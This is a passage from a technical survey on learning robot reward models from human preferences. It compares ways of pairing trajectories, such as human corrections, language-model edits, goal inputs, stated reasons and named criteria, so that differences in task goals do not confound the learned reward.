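Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, obtained pairs from moments when a person took over from a robot arm. They recorded ten steps of the person's commands, lasting a third of a second, and had the robot's policy generate ten steps from the same starting state. They assumed the person's actions were better, because the person had stepped in to correct the robot, and didn't ask anyone to compare the two.

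A model trained on these pairs scores possible actions, and its scores steer the policy without changing it. On four tasks of inserting plugs and connectors, the arm succeeded in 181 of 200 trials (90.5%), compared with 138 (69%) without steering. Training the policy directly to imitate the corrections gave 84.5%, so the comparisons may have added only a few percentage points. When the researchers reversed the labels at random, success fell to 63.5%, which shows that it mattered which member of each pair was labelled as preferred.

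The two sequences in each pair share only their starting state. After the first step, the person could react to what the arm was doing, while the robot's ten steps all came from a single observation and were never carried out. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that longer sequences may therefore give noisier comparisons.

These pairs also create a confounder, because every preferred sequence came from a person and every rejected one from the policy. A model could therefore learn to recognise human movement instead of good movement. To reduce this risk, the researchers scored each of the ten steps separately. When they gave the model the steps together, success fell to 77%. They suspect that the model had learned the person's control style, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

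### Editing one trajectory to make its counterpart

A designer can also copy a recorded trajectory and change a small part of it. The copy keeps the same target, starting position and surroundings, so any preference between the two must come from the edit.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, had a language model make the edits. The process starts from an ordinary comparison between two trajectories, in which language and vision models act as the judges. If they clearly prefer one trajectory, the method takes three steps:

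1. The language model identifies the moments that made this trajectory better.
2. It changes one of those moments to make the trajectory worse, for example by adding a hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. It may smooth two or three steps on either side. The software discards edits that change too much.
3. The language model compares the edited trajectory with the original. The pair enters the training data only if the original wins.

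Because the researchers know where the edit is, they can tell the reward model which steps should explain the preference. For original states $s_t$ and edited states $s'_t$, they add the loss

$$\sum_{t\ \text{edited}} \log\!\left(1+e^{\,r(s'_t)-r(s_t)}\right) \;+\; \sum_{t\ \text{not edited}} \big(r(s_t)-r(s'_t)\big)^2$$

The first sum rewards the model for scoring the original higher at the edited steps. The second penalises any difference in score elsewhere. If the remaining states are identical, their scores are already equal, so the second sum can only affect steps that the smoothing changed.

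To test how well the learned reward matched the true one, Wang and colleagues calculated $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a reward that does no better than a constant. Negative values are worse than a constant. These are the results for five of their simulated tasks:

| Task | Full method | Edits without the extra loss | No edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
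| Stacking a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

The full method did best on all five tasks. Without the extra loss, adding edited trajectories improved the match on three tasks and worsened it on two. An edited pair is therefore most useful when the reward model is trained with information about which steps differ.

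#### Unrealistic edits

The method assumes that a language model can edit a trajectory coherently, but a small change to one moment usually affects what follows. Suppose an arm moves 2 centimetres per step, and the edit makes it pause for five steps while leaving the rest of the recording unchanged. The arm then has to travel 12 centimetres in the next step to catch up. Smoothing spreads the jump over several steps, but the arm still moves faster than in the original.

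If edits often leave such traces, the reward model can learn to penalise the traces. Every edited trajectory in the training data lost its comparison, so looking edited predicts the label perfectly. The limit on edit size makes large jumps less likely but doesn't test whether the movement is physically possible. The final check doesn't either, since a language model could reject a trajectory because of the jump.

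With a simulator, the designer can avoid the problem by returning to the moment of the edit, applying the changed action and simulating the rest. The resulting pair is realistic, but the two may differ in many later steps, so the designer can no longer tell exactly which of those steps caused the preference.

Wang and colleagues add the edited pairs to the ordinary pairs, so any difference in goals within an ordinary pair still affects its label. It can also lead to wrong edits, because if a trajectory was preferred for having a nearer target, the language model may attribute the preference to the arm's movement and edit something that made no difference.

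### Giving the reward model the goal

The designer can also keep the pairs as they are and give the reward model the task conditions as inputs, so that training can attribute the conditions' effects to those inputs. For the reaching arm, this means adding the target's coordinates or distance. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes other ways to specify a goal. A written instruction is easy to provide and often works for simple tasks. A picture of the desired result can show physical details that are hard to put into words, and a demonstration also shows how to achieve the result. In a simulator, the goal can be a formal condition on the positions of objects.

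#### Refitting the smooth-and-jerky example

Let the reward be $a$ times smoothness plus $b$ times the target's distance. The judge still gives 1 point for smooth movement and deducts 1 point per metre. For random pairs of one smooth and one jerky episode, the judge and the model have these log-odds of preferring the smooth one:

| Target in smooth episode | Target in jerky episode | Judge | Model |
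|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m | −1 | $a + 2b$ |
| 3 m | 3 m | 1 | $a$ |
| 1 m | 1 m | 1 | $a$ |
| 1 m | 3 m | 3 | $a - 2b$ |

Setting $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ satisfies every row, so with enough labels the model learns the correct value of smoothness from the same random pairs that previously gave it the wrong sign. It also learns the deduction per metre, which it couldn't learn from closely matched pairs. If half of the judges fully allowed for the target's distance, the fitted deduction would fall to about half a point per metre and the value of smoothness would stay close to 1.

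The model needs more labels with these random pairs, because smoothness and distance tend to occur together. Each label gives about 0.07 units of information about smoothness, compared with 0.20 for a pair with equal targets, so the designer would need nearly three times as many labels for the same precision. Adding an equal number of same-style pairs, which help to measure the effect of distance, would reduce this to about twice as many.

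A model that takes the goal as an input can also learn that near and far targets need different swings, which it can't learn from matching alone.

#### When the model has the wrong form

The fit worked because the judge deducted a fixed amount per metre. Suppose instead that targets are at 1, 2 or 3 metres, and the judge deducts nothing at 1 or 2 metres but 4 points at 3 metres, which is out of the arm's reach. Of the smooth episodes, 40% have targets at 1 metre, 20% at 2 and 40% at 3. Of the jerky episodes, 10% have targets at 1 metre, 80% at 2 and 10% at 3.

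The average distance is 2 metres in both groups. But four times as many smooth episodes as jerky ones have targets out of reach, and a fixed deduction per metre can't account for this difference. When the model is fitted to random pairs of smooth and jerky episodes, it deducts 1.6 points per metre and gives smoothness a value of almost 0, although the true value is 1. Pairs with equal targets would give the right value without any assumption about how distance affects the judge.

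A separate deduction for each of the three distances would solve the problem here. A neural network can learn such a pattern from examples, but it needs enough of them, and every extra condition increases the number of patterns it might have to learn. Using both remedies is safer. If paired targets differ by at most 0.3 metres, an error in the assumed effect of distance affects the estimate much less, and the goal input can correct for part of the remaining difference.

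#### When goals never overlap

If every smooth episode has a target at 3 metres and every jerky one has a target at 1 metre, only the first row of the table remains. The data then say only that

$$a + 2b = -1$$

The correct solution, $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, satisfies this equation. So does $a = -1$ and $b = 0$, which would mean the judge dislikes smoothness and doesn't care about distance. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two solutions.

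In this case, a neighbour search with a distance limit fails visibly because it finds no smooth episode to pair with a jerky one. A reward model that takes the goal as an input still produces an answer, but the answer is arbitrary, and the model's test accuracy on similar pairs does not reveal this.

Partial separation is harder to notice. Suppose smooth episodes have targets between 2 and 3 metres and jerky ones between 1 and 2 metres. The model can estimate the effect of distance from pairs with the same style, then use it to adjust comparisons between styles. But the two styles cover different ranges, so this adjustment assumes that distance has the same effect in both ranges and for both styles.

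Kobalczyk and van der Schaar see chatbot reward models fail in much the same way and conclude that changing a model's architecture can help only to a limited extent. They recommend controlling the relevant factors during data collection instead of relying on whatever prompts users happen to write.

#### Other accidental correlations

A reward model can still use irrelevant features when it is given the goal. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in a picking task and always blue in a placing task. The reward model received a written instruction that mentioned the larger cube. When the researchers swapped the colours, the share of picking pairs in which the model ranked the right trajectory higher fell from 95% to 60%. A similar model that used camera images scored 17% after the swap, so it relied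 mostly on colour.

The goal itself can be a distractor, as the target's coordinates were in Tien and colleagues' reaching task. Like matching, this method can correct only for recorded conditions.

### Asking a narrower question

An overall preference combines everything the judge noticed. The designer can instead collect the reason for each preference, or ask about one aspect of the behaviour at a time.

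#### Stated reasons

Hwang and colleagues developed a method called ReCouPLe, which uses a short explanation such as "because the cube is larger". A language model turns the explanation into a list of numbers $\psi$, which defines a direction. The reward model represents a trajectory as a list $\phi$ of the same length and splits it into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

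Multiplying each part by the numbers for the task instruction gives two partial rewards, which add up to the total reward. Training makes the first explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the second towards the same value for both trajectories.

Suppose the total reward is the sum of one number for smoothness and another for everything else. Arm A has 3 for smoothness and 1 for everything else, while arm B has 1 and 4. The totals are 4 and 5, so the model predicts that B is preferred, but the judge prefers A "because it moves smoothly". Ordinary training could correct the prediction by changing either number. ReCouPLe predicts the preference from the smoothness numbers alone, which correctly favours A, and adds a penalty of (1 − 4)² = 9 for the difference in everything else. If that difference comes from the target's distance, the model learns to give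 distance less weight.

In the test with swapped colours, reasons raised accuracy from 60% to 82% for picking and from 82% to 94% for placing. With images, accuracy for picking rose from 17% to 71%. In the version without images, adding two more tasks reduced the benefit, and for one of them, pulling a cube, the model did slightly worse with reasons (86% compared with 91%). The method doesn't need a reason for every label. When only a quarter of the labels had reasons, accuracy for picking was 78%.

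A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always relevant. But people may not know why they preferred an episode, or may give a reason that depends on both the arm and its target. In another of Hwang and colleagues' experiments, one possible reason was that the trajectory "finishes at goal spot", which is easier for an arm with a near target. If a judge gives that reason for preferring a jerky arm with a near target, the method protects a comparison that the difference in targets made unfair.

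#### Named criteria

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators give a separate preference on each criterion. For a robot that puts toast on a plate, they wrote their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene and damage to the toast. They used 41 labels, many of them synonyms. The reward model takes a trajectory and the name of a criterion, and returns a score for that criterion.

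The policy then learns from trajectories tagged with all their scores. To use the policy, the designer asks it for high scores on the criteria that matter, so the designer rather than the judge decides how to trade one criterion against another.

On four real tasks, with 20 trials each, the robot's success rate averaged 75%, compared with 34% when annotators gave only overall preferences, even though the researchers collected about as many labels for most tasks. Each label also took less time to collect with named criteria, because annotators could give several labels after watching a pair of videos once.

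In a simulated task of placing two objects in order, however, named criteria did only slightly better than the same number of overall preferences (84% success compared with 79%, with standard errors of 6 to 9 percentage points). Success was 18% when the researchers averaged the scores for all criteria and trained the policy differently, so some of the benefit comes from how the policy uses the scores.

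For the smooth-and-jerky example, a judge could answer "Which arm moved more smoothly?" without considering the targets. Smooth movement would then win 73% of the time, even in badly mismatched pairs. If the judge still applied half the usual deduction for distance, smooth movement would win 59% of the time, and the learned preference would have the right sign but only about a third of its true strength.

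Naming a criterion helps less when the criterion depends on the task conditions. Objects started in different positions in all four of Torne and colleagues' real tasks. Suppose one piece of toast starts 30 centimetres from the plate and another starts 60 centimetres away. Two robots carrying them at 10 centimetres per second will take 3 and 6 seconds. A judge who compares speed by the time taken will prefer the first robot, although both moved equally fast. The designer could pair episodes with similar starting positions when judges compare speed, and use any pairs when they compare damage to the toast.

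Treating each goal as a separate criterion can remove some differences in goals. In one task, the robot had to put a cube into a blue, orange or yellow bowl, and annotators judged each pair of trajectories separately for each bowl. They could therefore compare trajectories with different destinations, because each question named the bowl. The robot later put the cube into the requested bowl 81% of the time, compared with 19% to 43% for policies trained on overall preferences. This method only specifies which goal to judge by, and doesn't correct for one bowl being easier to reach than another.

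### When each method fits

The choice depends mainly on whether the designer can make new recordings, which task conditions were recorded, and how much the designer knows about how those conditions affect the judge.

| Method | When it fits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run both options from the same conditions | A simulator or a reliable physical reset is available | Chance, and different best behaviour for different goals |
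| Draw several options on one recording | People can judge a short plan without seeing its outcome | Errors in imagining what would happen |
| Pair a human correction with the robot's plan | People already supervise the robot and take over when it errs | Human style as a confounder, and an assumed preference |
| Edit one trajectory | Small, local changes are physically plausible | Traces of editing, and unfair labels on ordinary pairs |
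| Give the reward model the goal | Goals overlap across behaviours, and labels are plentiful | Errors from a wrong form, and irrelevant features |
| Collect reasons | Judges can say accurately what decided their preference | Reasons that depend on the goal as well as the behaviour |
| Ask about named criteria | Judges can assess each criterion separately from the task's difficulty | Criteria such as speed that depend on the conditions, and the choice of weights |
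| Pair nearest neighbours | Many varied recordings exist, with a few important conditions on record | Small differences within pairs, unrecorded conditions, and episodes without a close match |
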